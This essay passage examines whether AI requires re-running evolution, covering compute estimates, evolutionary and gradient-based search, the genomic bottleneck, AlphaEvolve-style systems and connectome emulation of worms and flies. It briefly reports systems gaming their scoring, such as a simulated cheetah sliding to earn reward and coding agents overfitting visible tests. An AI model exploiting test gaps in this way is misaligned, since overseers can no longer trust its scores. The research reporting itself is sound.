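A civilisation will always find that its own ancestors became intelligent, but it could easily find that no other branch of the family tree did. On Earth, several other branches did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved their large brains independently. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, returns to its lair, and comes back to try again several times. Finally it wraps three arms around the bowl and pulls on the cork with another.

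Crows and humans have evolved separately for about 300 million years. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

So evolving learning, memory and tool use from a simple nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck, unless all these animals shared the luck. They may have, since they all inherited neurons, and their common ancestor may have had some less obvious feature that later made large brains possible. Eyes have a shared feature of this kind, since very different eyes in distantly related animals use the same family of light-sensitive proteins. If the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs made room for clever birds and mammals, crows and humans shared that luck too, but it is harder to see how it would have helped octopuses.

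We also learn little from the animals about how to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to do so may prevent others from following. A crow's brain might work in a way that cannot be extended to human thought, as a traditional chess program cannot be extended to medicine.

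The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is rare. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so human beings appeared when roughly 80 per cent of the available time had gone. If evolution typically produced intelligence in far less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. It would be a coincidence if the two times were about equal. That leaves the possibility that evolution typically takes far longer, in which case most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

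But the same dates limit how many unlikely steps there were. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet has. The chance that one such step happens within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*, so the chance that all of them do is roughly proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so in the first 80 per cent of the time available is therefore about 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

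The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 21 per cent of successful planets would finish with at least as much time left as the Earth had, which was about a billion years. With a hundred, the share falls to about one in five billion, because a successful planet would almost always finish with very little time left. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

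This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with a chance of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would fit the same dates, because the rare planets that got past it would still have had to do so in time. Shulman and Bostrom accept that intelligence may have been exceedingly hard to evolve, and claim only that the evidence rules out many of the ways it could have been hard.

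For engineers, the most important question is which steps in evolution were unlikely. If the unlikely step was the origin of life or the first cell with a nucleus, the galaxy may contain almost no other intelligent life, but AI is no harder to build, because computers need neither. Luck weakens the case for AI only if evolution needed it to design brains. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence separately from us, which is evidence that evolution didn't need such luck for much of the way from the first nervous systems to human brains. The evidence that we can build AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that we can find intelligent life elsewhere.

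### The cost of running evolution again

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it on a computer would take a great deal of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much by counting neurons. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, together they have about 10<sup>24</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals.

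A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOPS is the number of such operations per second. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS to run at natural speed. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so running a billion years of evolution in one year is more than enough, and it requires going 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than nature did. The computer would therefore need

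10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> FLOPS × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOPS.

Shulman and Bostrom compared this kind of figure with the 10<sup>16</sup> reached by Japan's K computer, a leading supercomputer at the time. They estimated that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing the 10<sup>21</sup>-fold gap would take about 140 years.

They give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS, because some models of a neuron are far more detailed than others. The upper end follows from their numbers, since the most detailed models they mention need about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS per neuron, but the lower end should be 10<sup>34</sup>. Their simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, and the least demanding models need up to a thousand times less, or about 1 FLOPS. A total of 10<sup>31</sup> would mean simulating a neuron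 with only one operation every 17 minutes. Correcting the mistake raises the lower end a thousandfold, which doesn't change their conclusion that the task is far out of reach.

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, later estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), one whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. One of her estimates was the total computation that all nervous systems have performed since they first evolved. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces a passage that gives the period as about 600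 million years, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Cotra's median estimate is about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in total.

To compare this with Shulman and Bostrom's speed, we have to multiply theirs by the 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year:

| What the computation covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training PaLM, a Google language model of 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Cotra's estimate from one human brain growing up | 10<sup>28</sup> |
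| Cotra's estimate from all of neural evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Shulman and Bostrom's method, cheapest neurons | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Shulman and Bostrom's method, simple neurons at 1,000 FLOPS | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |

Once the lower end is corrected, Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate is close to Cotra's. Both are far more computation than any real training run has used. The leading AI companies now rarely publish how much computation their largest models take. But even if one of them used ten thousand times as much in 2026 as Google used for PaLM, it would have to multiply that amount by four trillion to reach Cotra's figure for evolution.

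The same run would exceed Cotra's estimate based on a single brain, which counts only what a person's brain computes from birth to the age of 32. Her estimate from evolution is 10<sup>13</sup> times larger because it assumes that engineers also have to repeat what evolution did before that person was born. She thought neither estimate very likely to be right, and gave a weight of 10 per cent to the one from evolution and 5 per cent to the one from a single brain. She put most of the rest on estimates based on the size of neural networks.

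### What an engineer could leave out

These totals treat every operation as equally useful. Forecasters often use "effective" FLOP instead, which also account for how efficiently people can use the computation, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains. An engineer should be able to use it much more efficiently than nature did, because most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. For example, immune systems and parasites have adapted to each other for as long as both have existed, but someone evolving a program can ignore them.

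Evolution often selected against intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and learning has little benefit where most animals die young. An engineer can reward good reasoning directly, with tests that start easy and become harder. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, whereas a program can record such changes and stop making them. A short test may also be enough to judge a candidate without simulating its whole life.

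Suppose that rewarding intelligence directly saves a factor of 1,000, short tests save 100 and avoiding hopeless changes saves 10. Together they would reduce 10<sup>37</sup> FLOPS by a factor of a million, to 10<sup>31</sup>. But nobody has measured any of these factors, and multiplying them assumes that the savings don't overlap. They probably do, since a short test that rejects hopeless candidates leaves less to gain from never producing them. Shulman and Bostrom say that for all anyone knows, the total saving could be a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>. The smallest of these would still leave the engineer needing 10<sup>32</sup> FLOPS, far more than any computer can provide, while the largest would reduce the requirement to 10<sup>12</sup>, which a good laptop can provide.

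The estimate also leaves out the world the animals lived in, which a computer would have to simulate in some form along with their brains. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the particles, the task would be hopeless. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to live in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years.

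Shulman and Bostrom expect a simple artificial world, designed to reward reasoning, to work better than a copy of nature. Roli and colleagues would have reason to doubt this, since they think general intelligence consists largely in finding uses nobody listed in advance for things, and a simple world may contain few such uses. If so, seemingly wasteful parts of nature, such as weather, predators and awkward bodies, may have helped make intelligence general, and an engineer who left them out might build a system that was good only at the tests.

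Copying evolution could take even more computing power if intelligence arose on Earth by luck. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, an engineer who copied it faithfully would need about a million runs on average. Fitting all the runs into the same year would raise the requirement from 10<sup>37</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOPS.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings are large enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work, at least as a prediction for the near future. They therefore fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, in which engineers may use any method. The unsigned reply to Moravec supports this argument with the point that some designs are open to engineers but not to evolution. Every animal has to descend from animals that survived and reproduced, so evolution cannot scrap a working brain and start again with a better design.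 Engineers can do this with a program as often as they like, though they still have to find the better design.

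## Letting a process find the design

Engineers would not have to think up a better design themselves if they could set up a process that finds one. The argument from evolution rules this out with its third premise, that a machine can do only what people have written into it.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's child machine

The premise is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

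Lovelace was describing a particular machine, and the mathematician Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark did not settle what later machines could do. Turing added that machines often surprised him, because people who state a set of facts do not immediately see everything that follows from them. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines never surprise us, but a person still writes the whole program.

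His more important reply was a suggestion to save time by programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He thought a machine could hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person if it stored about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to write that much, provided they never threw anything away.

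Turing did not expect the first child machine to learn well. An experimenter would try to teach it, change its structure, and see whether the new version learned better. He compared the structure to hereditary material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He argued that the experimenter should be faster than evolution because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

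Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules can learn new ones without contradiction, because the rules that change are of a lesser kind than the rules that stay the same. He compared this to the US Constitution, which stays the same while Congress passes and repeals laws. Likewise, the junk-mail filter's weights change while the procedure for adjusting them does not. Turing expected the teacher of such a machine to know very little about what happened inside it, so Lovelace's remark sounded strange to him.

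In 1950 this was mostly a proposal. Turing had taught one child machine a few things with rewards and punishments, but he considered the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### Two ways to find a number

Artificial evolution and gradient descent are now the two main ways engineers let a process find a design. To see how both work, suppose a program predicts how many minutes a kettle takes to boil by multiplying the litres of water in it by a weight, *w*. Two litres took six minutes, so the best weight is 3, but the process has to find that value.

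Artificial evolution could find it like this:

1. Start with a population of four random weights, say 0.5, 2, 3.8 and 6.
2. Score them. They predict 1, 4, 7.6 and 12 minutes, so they are wrong by 5, 2, 1.6 and 6 minutes.
3. Keep the best two, 2 and 3.8, and discard the others.
4. Copy the survivors with small random changes, which might give 2.7 and 4.1.
5. Return to step 2 with the new population.

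In the second round, the weight 2.7 gives an error of only 0.6 minutes. It survives along with 3.8, and if their altered copies are 2.4 and 3.1, the smallest error in the third round is 0.2 minutes. The program keeps the changes that help, without ever working out in advance which way to change a weight.

Gradient descent does work out which way to go. Suppose it starts with *w* = 1. The prediction is 2 minutes, which is 4 too few. The program measures how bad this is by the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², whose slope is 4(2*w* − 6). At *w* = 1 the slope is −16, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The program moves the weight in that direction by a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05:

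*w* = 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8.

The prediction is now 3.6 minutes. The next step gives a weight of 2.28 and a prediction of 4.56. The error shrinks by 40 per cent with each step, from 4 minutes to 2.4 to 1.44, and after ten steps it is about a second and a half.

With a single weight, the choice of method hardly matters. With ten weights, a random change moves all of them in the right direction only once in 1,024 tries, although it can still help if it gets most of them right. Gradient descent finds the right direction for every weight in one calculation, even if there are billions, so engineers use it to train large networks. But it needs an error that changes smoothly. A line of program code can't be adjusted by a small amount such as 0.05, so people often use artificial evolution to improve programs.

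In both methods, as in natural selection, a simple procedure repeated many times produces a design that nobody wrote. Artificial evolution is closer to natural selection because it also has copying, random changes and unequal survival. But in the kettle example, a person chose the target and the computer compared every candidate with it. Natural selection has no target, and what helps a creature reproduce can change whenever its rivals, its prey or the climate change.

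Gradient descent has no population and makes no blind changes, so it looks more like learning than evolution. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that it has to serve as both. An animal inherits genes shaped by evolution and then learns from its own experience. A network that starts with random weights has no such inheritance, so its training must supply everything. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name as "supervised learning".

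### How much evolution wrote down

Evolution did not specify each connection in the human brain either. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes.

A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 450 terabytes. That is about 580,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair had something to do with the brain. Zador makes the same comparison with rounder numbers and calls the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". He says the shortfall is at least a factor of a million, but his figures give about 600,000.

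The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short: "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, though real brains have more complex wiring. Only very small nervous systems could do without such rules. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all possible connections between them has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, which is more than enough to store the table.

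This weakens the premise that people cannot write down evolution's design. If the design is a complete wiring diagram, evolution never wrote it down either, so people are not at a disadvantage because they can't. If the design is the set of growth rules, it fits in 775 megabytes, and researchers have already read the whole sequence, though they do not understand most of what it does. But a short description can be very hard to find, as Hutter's worry about Ω showed. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry and surroundings do much of the building. So the 775 megabytes limit what the DNA can specify, but an engineer might need much more information to grow a working brain.

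Zador also infers from the bottleneck that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals learn fast because they are born with highly structured brains. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born. Deer mice of one species, raised by foster mothers of another, still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. If Zador is right, Turing was wrong to hope that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

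Zador then argues that only a machine with a structure like the brain's could do everything people do. His analogy is an aeroplane, which flies faster than any bird but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. This directly defends the unstated premise that human-level intelligence requires evolution's design. But one of his examples in 2019 was language, at which he said networks could not approach a four-year-old. Language models have since easily passed that standard without a brain's wiring. Training on a vast amount of text evidently made up for whatever innate structure they lacked. His argument may be stronger for skills that leave less of a record, such as stalking prey.

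### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works from the start. A large network did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, while a small one stood in for the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small network calculated how strong the connection between them should be, so it could specify all of the large network's connections.

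The researchers trained a large network briefly, then trained a small one to predict the resulting weights. They replaced the large network's weights with those predictions and repeated the process. After 500 rounds, a small network with about 2,000 weights could generate a large one with 636,000, a 322-fold compression. The large network read 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any further training. Ordinary training from random weights reached 98 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent. With 1,038-fold compression, the score was still 79 per cent.

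In a harder test with colour photographs of subjects such as cats and aeroplanes, Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network 92-fold. It scored 76 per cent before further training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network. A network that played a simple video game kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500-fold.

Compression sometimes improved what a network learned. An uncompressed network controlling a simulated cheetah often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed networks learned to run normally, and adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by half. In other tests, rules learned from digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, and the compressed photograph network started with a higher score but learned no faster than an ordinary one.

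These experiments show that a network can do a task well without anyone specifying each connection in either the large network or the small one. They are much weaker evidence about how brains evolved. Even 3,500 is far below 580,000. Shuvaev and colleagues also used gradient descent in place of evolution, and let the large network's learning alter its "genome". Animals cannot do this, just as a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extended the approach to networks with internal loops, which can remember earlier inputs, and reported that the compressed networks also coped better than directly trained ones as the tasks became more complex.

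### Programs that nobody wrote

In the kettle example, a person decided what counted as success. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with no measure of success. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 "programs", each a string of 64 random characters in a very simple programming language in which most characters do nothing. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and separated the halves. Because programs in this language can overwrite themselves and each other, both halves could change.

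In 40 per cent of runs, programs that copy themselves arose and took over within 16,000 rounds. One of them copies itself, a character at a time, over whichever program it is paired with. Takeovers happened about as often without random mutations. In another minimal language, SUBLEQ, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a self-copier arise, although one they wrote by hand spread quickly. The shortest they could write was 60 characters long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

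They concluded that self-copiers came mainly from the programs' interactions. A team that included some of the same researchers later corrected this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a self-copier as soon as it appears, rather than after it has taken over. Interacting programs produced their first self-copier after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when programs were generated completely at random. But random generation took only 450,000 when the team made working instructions more common among the characters, and 94,000 with one more adjustment. Self-copiers needed interaction to spread, but interaction was not an especially good way to find them.

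Nobody wrote those self-copying programs, and nobody told the computer to favour copying, so they are a counterexample to the strict reading of the premise. People did write the programming language, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that it stays fixed throughout. But natural selection also works within laws of physics that it did not make. The experiment's real limitation is that a self-copying program is very far from one that can think.

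AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, produces much more useful programs because its changes are not blind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator program. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its collection and has a language model modify them. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, the best correct ones join the collection, and the cycle repeats.

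AlphaEvolve found an early success in multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers. Its method uses 48 multiplications, while the standard method, from 1969, uses 49. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Engineers use it too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, after earlier efforts had taken people months, and that a circuit it proposed went into the company's next generation of AI chips.

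Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied evolution to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running programs. They started with one agent, which studied a record of its failures, proposed an improvement, and rewrote its own code to include it. They tested each new agent on programming tasks and kept it in an archive if it could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants were the most likely to produce the next version, but even poor ones had some chance, because a change that looks useless now may help later.

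After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the experiment without self-modification or without the archive did worse. The agents could change their tools and ways of working, but not the language model's weights or the procedure for choosing parents.

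Later systems leave more of the search to the machine. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by how productive their whole line of descendants is. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), the open-source system CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. In *AgentDiscover* (October 2026), an agent decides which earlier attempts to read and what to try next, though people still supply the program that checks its results.

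### Who writes the test

A defender of the premise can reply that all these systems except the soup of self-copiers depend on a scoring rule that people wrote. In that sense, people still put the goal into the machine.

Newell and Simon's example of checkmate showed that people can have a test for a solution without having a design for one. Similarly, someone who knows only the rules of Go can tell who has won but knows very little about how to win. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules by playing against itself, and within three days it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People wrote the rules and the learning procedure, but they could not have written AlphaGo Zero's strategy because they did not know it.

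The objection is more serious for general intelligence, which nobody can test completely. Machines do exploit gaps in tests, as the simulated cheetah did by sliding on its back. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in systems like AlphaEvolve. The researchers rescored programs written for programming contests on tests that the search had not seen. On at least 30 per cent of the problems, two of the four systems had overfitted, doing better on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones.

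A scoring rule can produce an ability without describing it. Natural selection in effect scored our ancestors by how many offspring they left. That score didn't directly measure reasoning or language, but selection favoured intelligence where it helped. Predicting the next word is a similarly simple test. Reasoning would help a model predict the last line of a detective story, where the detective names the murderer. So engineers may not need a complete definition of general intelligence, though they do need a task that rewards it broadly enough. Whether a system trained this way will have the goals its makers intended is a separate problem.

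### Borrowed intelligence

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may be copying evolved intelligence rather than recreating it from scratch, much as someone can copy a watch without being able to invent one.

This is largely right about AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), AlphaEvolve relies on programming and reasoning abilities that its language model already has. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the model a "mutation operator" with knowledge of the subject. The model does the job of Turing's experimenter, who can guess which change will help. The success of these systems is therefore poor evidence that evolution from scratch would work.

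Another reason for caution is that a high final score does not show how much a system invented. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of such systems and found that a better score could come from a new method, from adjusting the numbers in an old one, from recombining ideas the model already knew, or from fitting the test too closely. Adjusting numbers was the most common kind of change, though changes to a program's basic structure were more likely to help. About 30 per cent of the lines of code added during the search were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier.

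However, a system can go beyond what it borrows. The improved solutions to mathematical problems were not in the text the models learned from, since nobody had found them yet. The language model proposed changes based partly on human knowledge, and the evaluator could identify a better result than any human had produced. People make discoveries in a similar way. A mathematician learns from books and teachers, and inherits the genes for a brain that can learn mathematics.

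Borrowing also explains how engineers could train capable models with a tiny fraction of the computation that Cotra estimated for all of neural evolution. Human writing contains much of what evolution and thousands of years of culture produced, so a model can learn from the results without repeating the history. Language models therefore don't prove that engineers can repeat evolution. But the argument from evolution claims that human beings cannot build an intelligent machine, and building one with the help of human writing would still refute it. The objection that models borrow from people supports the argument only if machines cannot learn some necessary part of intelligence, as Denning says of tacit knowledge.

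AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes learn without human examples. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. Self-play is much harder to set up for running a hospital or comforting a friend.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the same mistake. They try to build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then stalls, and a more general method that can use much more computing power eventually overtakes their approach. The methods he had in mind were search and learning.

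Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers wanted programs to use human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching vast numbers of positions. Sutton gave similar accounts of Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the contents of minds were too complex for people to write down, and that researchers should build systems "that can discover like we can".

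Sutton agrees with the doubters that people cannot write out a mind, but he thinks they can build one. His history fits the expert systems well. It is weaker support for a general law, because he chose the examples after seeing which methods won, and people have forgotten most of the general methods that used a lot of computing power and failed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and preparing their data. He cited convolutional networks, which people designed to suit images. Brooks also objected that learning systems need far more examples than people do, and that researchers could not count on computers improving as fast as before.

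Zador also stresses the value of built-in structure, and a theorem he cites supports part of his case. It shows that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data, so every method needs an inductive bias, as Guerzhoy also argued about the Ingenia theorem. But people don't have to supply a strong bias by hand. In 2020, Google researchers found that a network with much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network could do better when trained on a very large collection of pictures, but did worse when trained on fewer. Built-in knowledge and data can partly replace each other, and Sutton's lesson applies best where data and computing power are plentiful.

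Sutton does not regard language models as a clear success for his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use enormous computing power but also depend on a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Engineers have combined the two approaches by first training a model on human text and then rewarding it for solving problems that a program can check.

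## Copying an evolved brain

Training and artificial evolution both search for a design that works. Copying a brain could skip the search, because evolution has already done it. Copying is also the most direct test of the claim that people cannot write down evolution's design.

Brain emulation means recording a brain's structure and running a model of it on a computer. To show why this takes more than simulation, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

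The usual plan has six steps:

1. Preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few hundred-thousandths of a millimetre thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. Trace every neuron from slice to slice. This gives a connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
3. Estimate how strong each connection is, and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.
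4. Choose equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs.
5. Run the equations, ideally with a simulated body attached.
6. Compare the result with the neurons and behaviour of living animals.

The first two steps have advanced the most. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

### The roundworm

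The first connectome was of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published it in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

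Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that does everything the worm does. This is partly because White's diagram combined pieces of five different animals, and because it shows which neurons connect but not what effect a signal has on the neuron that receives it. Suppose neuron A connects to B, and B to C. If both A and B excite their targets, activity in A switches C on, but if B inhibits C instead, activity in A switches C off. Since each of the 302 neurons could be excitatory or inhibitory, the same diagram fits 2<sup>302</sup>, or about 10<sup>91</sup>, different networks.

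Biologists have since ruled out most of these, but they have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to estimate many of the missing values from other species.

Worm neurons also communicate outside the wiring by releasing more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small molecules that can reach cells with no synapse to the neuron releasing them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on individual neurons and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring diagram.

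OpenWorm's model can crawl, but its simulated body sends no information back to its neurons. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects neurons and body in both directions and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. The slow progress since 1986 is only weak evidence that a worm is impossible to copy, because for most of that time biologists had no way to collect the missing data. They first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and even now they can record only about half of the neurons at once.

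### The fruit fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and scientists, trained staff and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Where the map overlaps with an earlier one of another fly, the strong connections mostly agree, but one region involved in learning smells varies a good deal between individuals.

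Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this wiring into a working model with very little added. They modelled 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same two equations, where *v* is a neuron's voltage and *g* is the input it is receiving:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value of −52 millivolts, at a rate set by *T* = 20 milliseconds. The input fades faster, with *τ* = 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and resets. For each synapse between the sending and receiving neurons, a spike adds 0.275 millivolts to the receiver's *g*, or subtracts it if the sender is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron would fire only if spikes arrived at about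 162 excitatory synapses at once.

Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust only one value, the 0.275. They took the others from earlier studies, and software predicted from the microscope images which neurons were inhibitory.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its mouthpart fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the neuron fired in only one run out of 100. So the result depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size.

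The model also predicted that activating one group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Shiu and colleagues found both effects when they used light to activate the same neurons in living flies. Biologists had previously thought these neurons attracted flies to weakly salty food.

The model was right on 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that could be tested. That figure overstates how well it did, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a certain type of neuron would make a fly extend its mouthpart, and most types do not. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92 of the 106, but would have missed all 14 types that do have this effect. The model found 10 of them. On the other 58 predictions it was right 84 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that emulation requires prediction,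 could fairly say that the model is not accurate enough for engineering, but its accuracy is high for something built from a wiring diagram and one adjustable number.

### Flies in simulated bodies

The 2024 map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In 2026 researchers published maps of both together, first for a female fly and then for a male. The female's map has around 160,000 neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. The male's has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

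In March 2026, before either of these came out, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain is essentially Shiu and colleagues' model. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The brain model calculates a response, and the program converts the activity of a handful of output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "walk faster", which separate controllers carry out by moving the legs.

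Those controllers learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the copied brain steers but does not work out how to walk. The team also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The simulated fly cannot learn, and what it sees has little influence on what it does. Eon Systems itself warns against treating it as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour.

The walking proves little, as a rival experiment shows. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to the fly's body and trained the combination until it walked. A worm has no legs, so the ability must have come from the training. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another simulated fly that walks and flies under the control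 of a trained network, with no copied brain. The feeding results are better evidence than any of these videos, because Shiu and colleagues checked what happened when they scrambled the connections.

After the male's map came out in September, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of them did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of one said the fly had practised a single song too much and could not play others. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed tests of success, which the field still lacks.

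### From a fly to a human brain

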